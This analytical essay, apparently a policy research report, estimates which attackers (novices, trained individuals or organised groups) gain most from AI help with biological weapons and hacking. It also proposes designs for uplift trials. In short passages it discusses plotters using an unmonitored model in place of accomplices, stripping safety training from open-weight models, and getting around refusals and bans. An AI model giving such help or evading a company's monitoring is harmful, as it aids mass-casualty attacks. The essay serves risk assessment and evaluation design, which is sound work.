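AI could also ease the problem of trust among conspirators. Every extra member of a plot may talk, lose their nerve or turn out to be an undercover agent, like the FBI agents to whom Rezwan Ferdaus described his drone plan. Suppose each member has an independent 10% chance of giving the plot away. The chance of exposure is then 41% for a group of five and 19% for a group of two, so replacing three helpers with a model would more than halve the risk. This works only if nobody is monitoring the model, because a company that checks its chatbot for misuse could also discover the plot.

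### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The main objection is that written advice, however good, does not give people the skill to carry it out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* illustrates this with the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon, then sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it until a team of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years, for a total of five.

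Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Individuals have skills from years of practice, including some they don't know they have. Teams develop shared knowledge that no member fully has and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisations have habits of working and reasoning that affect whether experiments succeed. On this account, a model might pass on some of what an individual can explain, but not what a team or an organisation knows.

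In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In an earlier version of the paper, they also wrote that common tests overlook how AI can help skilled people as well as unskilled ones.

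Neither side's examples settle the question. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can learn difficult practical work, but not how many others tried and failed. An explosive also doesn't have to be kept alive, as many biological agents do, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that contamination sometimes defeated even the American and Soviet biological programmes. The conversations with models tested whether the instructions were accurate, not whether a novice could follow them. On the other side, Stepnogorsk was trying to produce a weapon at a scale that a small group might never attempt, and its staff worked from a protocol, whereas a model can answer questions.

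Hong's wet-lab trial gives some support to each view, since novices did much better at cell culture than at the full set of tasks. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a real barrier, but a much bigger one at some steps than at others.

A model's advice also has to be checked, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even experts would have to do this in the laboratory. People with some relevant training are still better placed than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. A militia with one competent biologist might therefore get more from a model than one with the same money and workshop but no biologist.

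Materials and laboratory space are harder for a model to supply. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the move from computer to physical world a "significant pinch point". She also points out that laboratories are becoming more automated and standardised, for good reasons such as safety and reproducibility, which may reduce the need for practical skill. Money is less of a fixed limit, because AI has already helped criminals extort it. But a group with stolen money still has to find suppliers and avoid attracting attention.

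### Who gains at ordinary work

Economists have studied the same question in ordinary jobs, where they can compare thousands of people with and without AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant. Problems resolved per hour rose by 34% among novices and low-skilled agents but hardly changed among the most skilled. A later version of the study found an average gain of 15% across all agents and small declines in quality among the best. The assistant was trained on successful agents' conversations, so it could pass their methods on to people who did not yet know them.

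*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an AI assistant diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions for customer-service agents. With the assistant, weaker agents received higher customer ratings. But the top fifth of agents received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents handle several conversations at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used AI.

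AI advice to small businesses in Kenya had the opposite effect. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some entrepreneurs an assistant based on GPT-4 and found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

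*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, offers an explanation for this contrast. AI narrows gaps between users when it supplies expertise that the weaker ones lack, or when its output on the task is reliably good. It widens them when users must decide for themselves what to accept. A support agent handling a refund request can usually send the suggested reply, but a shopkeeper has to judge whether a plausible idea suits the shop.

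Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested a task of the first kind. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem from information they were given and write a reply to their boss. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. When the AI users then answered follow-up questions without the assistant, the gap was 0.200, so the less educated had kept part of their gain. But the task needed no specialist knowledge and took about 20 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a project lasting months.

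Skill at using AI can matter more than knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students spent three days learning a technical topic, either with ChatGPT or with other resources. The gains from AI depended on how well students could question the model and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Those who were poor at this gained little, and some did worse. Giving novices a map of the topic reduced the differences between them. An organisation could give its weaker members similar guidance, much as Islamic State gave its drone pilots a printed form.

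Most parts of a biological weapons project are more like the Kenyan shop than the support desk, because the user has to choose among suggestions and may wait days or weeks to learn whether one worked. Hackers often find out at once, since a stolen password either works or doesn't, so a beginner can try the next suggestion without understanding why the last one failed. This may be why attackers with little skill have already got real results from AI in hacking.

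### From assistants to agents

Most of these workplace studies tested assistants that make suggestions. Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, may benefit different people. In the economic model of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), AI that can only assist helps the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that works autonomously mainly helps the most knowledgeable. One intuition is that an expert can direct many AI workers, whereas advice is most useful to somebody who knows little. But in the model, the most knowledgeable people lose from AI's introduction once it knows as much as they do.

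Programming is the best field for checking this prediction because programmers adopted agents early. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined the work of 160,097 developers and found that experienced ones became more productive with AI, while those early in their careers showed no significant benefit. The developers chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Cruces and colleagues review three field experiments with 4,867 developers that found larger gains among the less experienced, but those experiments tested a coding assistant rather than an agent.

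Data from Cursor, a programming tool, show both patterns. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, less experienced workers were more likely to accept suggestions from its autocomplete feature. When using agents, experienced developers accepted more of the code and were more likely to plan before starting. This reversal fits the economic model, although accepting code doesn't prove that it was good.

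Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28–33% for people at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts.

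Knowledge of the problem mattered more than knowledge of programming. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. If misuse follows the same pattern, a biologist who can't program could do computer work that once required a programmer, and a working knowledge of biology might be nearly as useful as deep mastery. But Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcripts, so a session that went badly may have made its user look less expert. There was also no comparison group without AI, so the figures show who succeeded with the agent but not who gained most from it.

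Experienced programmers did not always benefit from AI. In a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, they took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a second trial, which began that August, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks the true improvement is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The two trials show that results about experts can go out of date quickly, but neither included beginners, so they cannot show whether beginners or experts gain more.

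Agents can also leave users unable to manage what they have made. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent helped students finish the initial task, but those who used it understood the code less well and were no better prepared to extend it alone. This is a minor problem while the user can ask the agent again, but a serious one if the agent is wrong or the company has cut off access.

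Even a very productive agent may add little to the final result if people still have to do other parts of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers and found that successive generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. According to a summary from MIT Sloan, the human bottlenecks are reviewing changes and launching apps.

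Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other, and zero would mean not at all. Suppose, for illustration, that AI effort *A* and human effort *H* count equally. A standard formula with this elasticity is

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling AI effort alone raises output by about 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output. The invented five-step project had a ceiling for a similar reason. This limit applies to a lone user but not to an organisation that can add people as well as AI.

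The elasticity is for software, and it will probably change as agents learn to review and release their own work. Hacking has fewer physical steps than biology, so AI could remove more of its human bottlenecks. In biology, the equivalent would be a laboratory that carries out a model's instructions with little human help.

### Shops, companies and downloads

Armed groups get drones from shops and traders, and across borders, and governments can interfere at each point, as China's export limits did in Myanmar. Manufacturers usually have little control over a drone once it is sold, although DJI did restrict where its drones could fly. AI companies have much more control over the models they host. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) notes that these companies can monitor how people use a model, update its filters, block a user or shut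 the model down.

Controls of this kind probably shift the gains towards capable groups. A casual novice may give up after a refusal or a ban, while an organisation can look for a way around it. Some individuals find one too, as the French hacktivist did. Still, AI companies can monitor their customers and stop them partway through an attack, which drone sellers could not do.

Open-weight models remove that control. Anyone who has downloaded one can copy it and train away its safety behaviour, and the developer can't recall it. Zhang cites an estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, somewhat longer than the estimates AISI cites. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, its open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model at the time.

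A downloaded model is also never used up. Anyone with a copy can run it as often as they like and make more copies for almost nothing. This favours small actors, who struggled to replace lost drones. But running many agents at once takes expensive computing power, so organisations with money keep an advantage in work that depends on volume.

### Failures, defences and a single success

Drone users had many chances to learn from their own crashes and from other groups' videos. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues compare armed groups' early attempts to the rough first version of a product that a company releases to learn from its users. AI companies, like drone manufacturers, keep improving their products for ordinary customers. Hackers also lose little when an attempt fails, so they can learn from thousands of failures.

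People attempting biological weapons have far fewer chances to learn by trial and error than drone builders do, because their experiments are slow and they can't openly share their mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that hinder learning. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, even the prospect of an inspection or police activity seems to have disrupted the work. The risk of detection therefore favours states and groups that control territory, as it did with Islamic State's workshops. AI could weaken that advantage if its advice reduces the number of experiments a group needs, but the remaining experiments would be just as visible.

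Defences against drones eventually came, but late, whereas some defences for hosted AI models can be in place before the first serious attack, because companies can test a model and add safeguards before releasing it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that sets out nine strategies against a range of actors and calls the risk from such weapons potentially catastrophic but manageable. Hacking may be harder to defend against in the short term. Zhang points out that defenders must guard against every method of attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage at first.

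Defences also change who benefits. In Myanmar, jamming hurt small groups most. Better cybersecurity should likewise stop attackers who depend on old weaknesses sooner than it stops those who can find new ones. An open-weight model also becomes less useful for cyberattacks over time, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds, whereas biological knowledge does not go out of date so easily.

Drones and engineered pathogens differ most in how much harm one successful attack can do. Few of Islamic State's drone attacks seem to have killed anyone, so the group needed a steady supply of drones, bombs and pilots to have any effect on the battle, and much of its organisation existed to keep the attacks going. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that engineered pathogens can reproduce and spread around the world. A biological attacker might therefore have to succeed only once. If so, it would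 not need the ability to attack repeatedly, which separated Islamic State from its imitators.

This makes small actors more dangerous in biology than the drone record would suggest, but it does not make their first success any easier. The difference also makes the eventual arrival of drone countermeasures less reassuring. Armies could withstand the first hundred drone attacks and learn from them. Most break-ins to computer systems leave defenders a similar chance to recover and improve, but a pathogen that spreads widely might not.

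## Do many unskilled attackers add more risk than a few capable ones?

A tool can help each capable group far more than it helps each novice and still add more risk through novices, because there are so many of them. The risk it adds through each kind of attacker depends on how many try, how much the tool improves their chances, and how much harm each success does.

In a 2026 forum exchange about an uplift trial, a commenter used numbers to argue for worrying about novices. If one person in a million would kill millions of people given the chance, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2, so probably none, among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. The first group is 1,500 times as large. If everyone willing tries, the trained people are the greater danger only if each is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as an untrained one.

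That is a high bar, but a capable group could clear it in the invented five-step project. The group is about 2,100 times as likely to succeed as the novice without AI, but only about 70 times as likely with it. If 1,500 novices tried for every capable group, the groups would account for 58% of expected successes before AI and about 4% afterwards. Novices would become the main danger even though AI raised each group's chance of success by many more percentage points than each novice's.

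AI adds about 19 percentage points to the group's chance and half a point to the novice's, so one group's gain equals that of about 38 novices. Novices therefore add about 40 times as much risk as the groups if there are 1,500 novices per group, but the groups add nearly twice as much if there are only 20.

The table starts from 100 novices per group and changes one assumption at a time. In the row on harm, each success by the group counts three times.

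| Assumption changed | Expected successes AI adds among novices | Expected successes AI adds for the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Only 30 novices try | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Police stop 70% of novices but no groups | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Novices have a 0.05 chance on each hands-on step, not 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| A group's success does three times as much harm | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Everybody can make ten independent attempts | 4.9 | 0.15 |
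| AI raises every step to 0.9 for everybody | 59 | 0.42 |

Any one of the first four changes would make the group the larger source of added risk. The last two changes favour novices. Ten attempts reduce what AI adds for the group, because the group would probably have succeeded at least once without AI. But few novices would have the money or patience for ten attempts.

### The chain from intent to attack

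Sandberg and Nelson's model in *Who Should We Fear More* covers actors of every level of power, from biohackers and disgruntled postdocs to governments. Their chain runs from an actor's intent, through developing and using a biological agent, to the harm it does. If there are N independent steps, *s(x)* is the S-shaped curve for the chance that an actor with power *x* passes one of them, and the number of actors falls as a power law with exponent *a*, then

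expected attacks by actors with power *x* ∝ *x*⁻ᵃ × *s(x)*ᴺ

The first term favours weak actors, and the second favours strong ones by more as N grows. Suppose a weak actor passes each step half the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one. A strong actor is then 1.8ᴺ times as likely as a weak one to complete all N steps. With 12 steps, that ratio is about 1,160, so a successful attacker is slightly more likely to be strong. With 11 steps, it is about 640, so a successful attacker is more likely to be weak. With six steps, a successful attacker is about 29 times as likely to be weak as strong.

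Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step does most to limit who succeeds. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that for the worst biological weapons, one step is far harder than the rest. To cause a global catastrophe, Montague thinks, an engineered organism must be new to its victims and able to spread widely. How it spreads depends mostly on the people or environment it meets, so an attacker could not predict this from the organism's design alone and would have to test it in realistic conditions. Montague judges such testing to be tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. AI would not remove this obstacle, because the attacker would still lack real-world data. Only an actor with great resources and a deliberate plan to do harm could overcome it.

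Sandberg and Nelson report in their abstract that if an attack occurs, the expected culprit is powerful, unless the number of steps is small. The argument about testing therefore mostly strengthens their conclusion, though Montague presents it as a correction, claiming they found that weak actors make up most of the danger.

It also covers only new organisms. An attacker who uses a known pathogen can skip the hardest step. Montague replies that doctors would recognise a known disease and might already have vaccines for it, but Righetti estimates a 20% chance that releasing a known virus would cause more than 10,000 deaths. That would be a disaster even if it were much smaller than the global catastrophes that concern Montague.

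A forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Montague about catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity. It attributes most of the risk to terrorists and other non-state actors, because many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The author thinks technical limits have kept bioterrorism rare and small so far. The author also thinks states would seldom release such a weapon on purpose, so more than 80% of the risk from their programmes comes from accidents and unauthorised releases. The author admits relying on "vibes and heuristics". The post differs from Montague largely on whether the most difficult step will become easier.

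### Who has tried

The commenter's calculation is based on the assumption that the wish to kill is equally common at every level of skill. The two best-known cases suggest otherwise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with advanced scientific training, including Seiichi Endo, who had studied viruses and genetic engineering in graduate school in Kyoto. According to Righetti, the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. It tried and failed to produce biological weapons, then turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

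In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army biodefence laboratory. Scientists quoted in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, called the letters the only large-scale misuse of research up to that time. Ivins's suspected motive was to win support for his vaccine research. If so, he was not among the one in a million people who want mass death, and the commenter's calculation would not have counted him.

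Both cases involved highly trained people, which would be surprising if willingness were equally common at every level of skill. But the known cases are a biased sample, because an untrained person who wanted a biological weapon and gave up after a week would leave no trace. Aum also shows that money and training do not guarantee success, so a 0.7 chance of completing each step may be too high for a capable group.

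Evidence on attackers' education is thin. Righetti cites a database of 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of them seem to have had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). People with such degrees make up about 9% of those Righetti thinks could afford the attempt. If the 13 came from that population, STEM graduates were about ten times as likely as others to try. But 13 cases is a small sample, and the same selection effect applies. The figure also concerns biological weapons, not terrorism in general, and violent biologists may be more likely than other violent people to think of using a pathogen.

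Righetti accounts for differences in willingness when estimating attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people who are not acting for a larger organisation. The estimate covers 220 million people without doctorates in laboratory biology and about 150,000 with them, a ratio of nearly 1,500 to one, much like the commenter's. But Righetti assumes that in any year 0.3 per million of those with doctorates would try to make a virus, compared with 0.03 per million of those with bachelor's degrees in STEM and 0.01 per million of everybody else. On these assumptions, people without such doctorates would make about 58 attempts for each attempt by somebody with one.

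The next table multiplies the number of attempts by Righetti's assumed success rates in the laboratory and in getting past practical obstacles such as DNA order screening and the police. The AI is the hypothetical laboratory coach described earlier, which also helps with planning.

| Education | People | Attempts a year before AI | Chance of an attack in a year before AI | Chance with AI | Increase |
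|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.045 | 0.60% | 1.21% | 0.60 points |
| STEM bachelor's degree | 20 million | 0.6 | 0.16% | 3.43% | 3.28 points |
| Everybody else | 200 million | 2 | 0.05% | 1.04% | 0.99 points |

People with doctorates are the main danger before AI, but those with bachelor's degrees account for two-thirds of the added risk. There are many of them, and many are close enough to success for coaching to make a difference. Righetti's own simulations give a lower starting figure of 0.35% for people with doctorates, but the same ranking before AI.

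The results depend heavily on how willing each group is to attempt an attack. If all three groups were equally willing, people with doctorates would be the smallest source of risk even before AI, at about 16% of the total. If the rate of attempts among people with doctorates were above roughly 1.6 per million, they would add the most risk with AI. Righetti puts that rate between 0.03 and 3 per million, so the ranking could easily change. Righetti's calculation also assumes a jump in laboratory success among people with bachelor's degrees, which no published trial has shown.

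AI could make people more willing to attempt an attack as well as more able to carry it out. Righetti assumes that people without doctorates would try twice as often with AI, since a project is more attractive when it is more likely to succeed. Raising the laboratory success rate of people with bachelor's degrees to 10% would alone keep expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their rate of attempts to one per million would keep expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Making both changes would raise expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

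The comparison also depends on how long people persist. Of the people who spend a month on such a project, Righetti expects about 32% to continue for three months and 8% for a year. If a biologist needs three months and a novice needs a year, the biologist is four times as likely to last long enough. The commenter's ratio of 1,500 to one would then fall to 375 to one.

### Which users give the earlier warning?

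In the same forum exchange, the post's author replied that timing matters as well as numbers. By the time a model can guide a beginner through a whole project, models will have been helping partly trained people past the few steps that were stopping them for much longer. On this view, waiting for novices to succeed in trials means missing the point when partly trained users became dangerous.

The invented project supports this reply. If AI gradually improves the knowledge steps, the group reaches a one-in-four chance of success once each of those steps succeeds 80% of the time. The novice's chance never rises above 1% as long as the hands-on steps don't get easier. A trial of 100 novices with the AI from the example would have a 60% chance of recording no successes. But if 1,500 novices tried the project outside the trial, the same AI would add seven to eight expected successes. Tests with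 trained users can therefore give the earlier warning even when novices add more risk.

A warning several years ahead would give companies and governments time to prepare, but a warning only one model release ahead might not. There may be no warning at all for tasks that a model can complete by itself.

A common response is that capable groups are fewer and easier to watch. Montague recommends using intelligence agencies to look for the large research programmes that a serious weapon would need, instead of restricting everybody who works in biotechnology. Some evidence suggests that groups are easier to catch. In one study that Righetti cites, terrorist groups were arrested an average of 370 days after their first preparations, compared with 1,900 days for lone attackers. These figures leave out plotters who were never caught, and most terrorist plots do not involve biology.

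Authorities may also fail to stop a group they are watching. Police were already investigating Aum when it attacked the subway, and one of its aims was to disrupt that investigation.

Lone experts may be harder to spot than either groups or novices, because they have ordinary reasons to own equipment and order materials. Ivins handled anthrax as part of his job. Righetti assumes that, among people who could make a virus, about 67% of those with doctorates would also get past the practical obstacles, compared with 26% of those without. So the argument that capable attackers are easier to watch applies better to organisations than to trained individuals.

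### One catastrophe or thousands of crimes

In biology, one successful attack could kill more people than all the others combined. A review that Righetti cites counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Righetti estimates that an epidemic started by an attack would kill 2.5 million people on average, the same number as 500,000 attacks on the scale of the anthrax letters. A small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic accounts for much of an average like this. Small attacks add little to the total, so the risk depends heavily on who could cause the largest ones.

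Righetti's main estimate assumes that an attack is equally likely to become an epidemic whoever carries it out, but the typical expert and forecaster who reviewed it expected the chance to depend on the attacker's training. More skilled attackers might also cause deadlier epidemics. In a second scenario, where AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, although the number of people able to make a virus stays at about 981,000. If only capable groups could use that extra help, they might account for most of the expected deaths but few of the attacks.

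Most hacks do limited damage, so the number of attacks matters more. Hackers also lose little when an attack fails. A beginner with a 0.5% chance of breaking into each target can expect five break-ins from 1,000 targets. The attacker who breached more than 600 firewalls could move on from hard targets, which a person trying to make a pathogen cannot do.

But AI also lets skilled hackers attack more targets, so the number of hackers is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Suppose 300 beginners each attack ten targets and succeed 1% of the time. They will break into about 30. If one capable group uses AI agents to attack 3,000 targets and succeeds 5% of the time, it will break into about 150. The commenter counts people, which makes sense when each person can manage only one or two attempts, but for hacking the commenter would have to count attempts.

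Some cyberattacks are more like biological ones in this respect. Shutting down a power grid or a hospital network could do more harm than thousands of thefts, and many beginners would add little to that risk if none could get past the defences.

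## Whom should biological and cyber evaluations test?

Large AI companies have partly answered this question in their safety policies, which describe the users they most worry about helping. The policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. When a threshold specifies a kind of user, the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it without evidence about such users.

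### The users in current policies

Three policies in force in late 2026 are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Company | Biological thresholds | Cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps "novice" actors create known threats. Critical: can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: can attack well-protected systems "without human intervention" |
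| Anthropic | Existing weapons: helps people "with basic technical backgrounds". New weapons: replaces scarce expertise for a "well-resourced team" | None |
| Google | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that adds severe harm | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe harm |

OpenAI defines a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate STEM degree. The English and philosophy graduates in Zhang and Knight's trial would probably not count as novices under OpenAI's policy, while many of the students in Hong's laboratory would. On Righetti's assumptions, AI adds the most risk through people with STEM degrees, so it is sensible to worry about this group.

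Anthropic's second threshold concerns much stronger groups, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), but the current policy has no separate biological threshold for states.

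OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both pair less skilled users with known weapons and highly skilled users with new ones. Neither company has a threshold for trained people making a known weapon. Three biologists with doctorates, little money and no experience of virology would be too skilled for the first threshold. They would be too poorly funded for Anthropic's second, and a known virus would not meet its requirement for a new weapon. A model may help this team several releases before it helps people with basic training, and nothing in the wording of the thresholds would require stronger safeguards then. The companies could reply that the first threshold protects against both groups, since anything that helps people with basic training will also help this team, but that protection would start only when a model reached the threshold. The gap matters more for companies still approaching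 the first threshold than for Anthropic's best models, which already have safeguards in case people with basic training could misuse them.

Google's threshold could cover those three biologists, because it describes users by their resources and not their training. Google also writes that low to medium resourced actors are likely to get the most uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends only moderate protection for a model's parameters, partly because such actors would struggle to steal them. If states gained more than Google expects, that protection could be too weak. Knowing who gains therefore helps a company decide how well to guard a model and whom to refuse.

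The cyber thresholds don't specify a kind of attacker. OpenAI's describe what a model can do, mostly by itself, and Google's describe the resulting harm. Leaving out the attacker makes some sense for hacking, where a model can do much of the work, but it lets the companies decide whether to test beginners, criminals or nobody.

OpenAI's wording may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical cyber threshold. Anthropic's wording may be more stable for now, since the company still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

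Companies also have legal duties to assess these risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its practices for models that the Act covers, and OpenAI says the risks it assesses under the framework include hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic addresses a Californian law, SB 53, in a separate compliance document. But the AI Act does not require trials with human participants or specify how skilled any participants should be, so companies still decide whom to test.

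### Recruiting across levels of skill

A trial could show who gains most by recruiting people at several skill levels and giving them all the same work. The levels might be complete beginners, science graduates with no laboratory training, half-trained people with a year or two of practical work, biologists with doctorates in other specialities, and specialists. The half-trained are especially important to test because they may be only one or two skills short of success, and trials so far have mostly tested people well below or well above their level.

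Job titles are a poor measure of skill. Of two biologists with doctorates, one may have spent ten years at a laboratory bench and the other ten years at a computer. Researchers could give each participant a practical test without AI before the trial, then compare people with and without AI who had the same starting score. If the gain from AI in percentage points fell steadily as starting skill rose, novices would benefit most. If the gain rose and then fell, Wiblin's S-shaped curve would be right, and the people to worry about would be those near the peak.

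Comparing people with similar starting scores also avoids the common mistake of crediting AI with all of the low scorers' improvement. People who score badly on the first test through bad luck tend to do better on the next one, with or without AI.

Evaluations need to measure skill with AI separately from knowledge of the subject, because it can matter more. Researchers could recruit experienced AI users at every level of subject knowledge, or coach half the participants at each level in using AI for several days. Otherwise, a trial's result would reflect how well people use AI today and would become too low as they improve.

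Some participants should work in small teams, because organisations in the drone wars did much better than individuals with the same aircraft. Evaluators should compare each team of three with three people working alone, who have three chances to succeed. If each person working alone with AI has a 15% chance, at least one will succeed 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³), so a team would have to do better than 39% to show that teamwork itself adds something. If teams did no better than that, AI might be replacing some of what an organisation used to provide.

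### Designing the work

The comparison group should have the best alternative to AI that a real attacker would have. In Hong's trial, nobody could ask another person for help, which made the comparison clean but unrealistic. Researchers could let both groups write to experts and post questions in forums, and AI would still be the only planned difference between them.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as having no AI. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Unless researchers block such answers, a participant who uses an ordinary search engine may get one written by today's AI, which none of these baselines includes. A trial can therefore find little uplift over today's internet even though a model has crossed a company's threshold.

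Trained participants should do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without. Half would start with AI and half without it, so that practice on the first task does not favour either condition. This design, called a crossover, compares each participant with themselves, so differences between participants matter much less. Separate groups with and without AI are better for novices, because much of what AI does for a novice is teaching, and a novice who used AI first would take that knowledge into the second task.

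The work should last for weeks, as it did in Hong's laboratory, because patience is one of the things a lone attacker may lack. Hourly pay hides a lack of patience because it rewards people for turning up. Researchers could pay part of the money as a bonus for finishing, to give participants a reason to persist. They should count dropouts as failures and record when and why they left.

Participants should also have to complete the whole chain, using the product of each step in the next. Suppose a project has six steps and a participant completes each one 80% of the time. They will finish the whole chain only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), but researchers who supply good materials at the start of every step will record a success rate of 80%. Researchers should still record progress through the steps, since it shows where people get stuck, but should not treat it as a measure of how many could finish.

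Finally, researchers could test complementary inputs directly by giving participants either a small or a generous budget for equipment and materials, with or without access to AI. The hypothetical results below show how to interpret such a trial.

| Invented result | Without AI | With AI | Absolute gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Generous budget | 15% | 35% | 20 points |

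In this example AI does little for people who lack money, so lack of money is limiting its effect. If AI added the same number of points under both budgets, money would not be the limit. A small budget also makes mistakes harder to recover from, as it did for the rebel group in Myanmar that stopped flying after losing seven drones. Other versions of the trial could vary access to an experienced technician or to better equipment. Researchers could test only one or two such variations, because detecting a difference between two gains takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a single gain of the same size.

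### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose researchers expect 5% of people to succeed without AI and want to detect a rise to 15% with it. The usual standards are an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, an approximate formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

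The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or about 138 people per group and 276 in total. Hong's trial had little more than half that total. If attendance were no better than in that trial, researchers would need to recruit about 165 people per group for 138 to attend nearly every session.

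Even a trial with 138 people in each group would give an imprecise result. If 7 people succeeded without AI and 21 with it, the success rate would be three times as high with AI, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 1.3 to 6.8. The absolute gain would be about 10 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 17. Researchers should report both measures with their intervals, because saying only that AI "triples" success would hide this uncertainty.

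The formula also shows which users are easiest to study. The next table applies it to Righetti's assumed success rates before and after AI coaching.

| Education | Assumed rise in success | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
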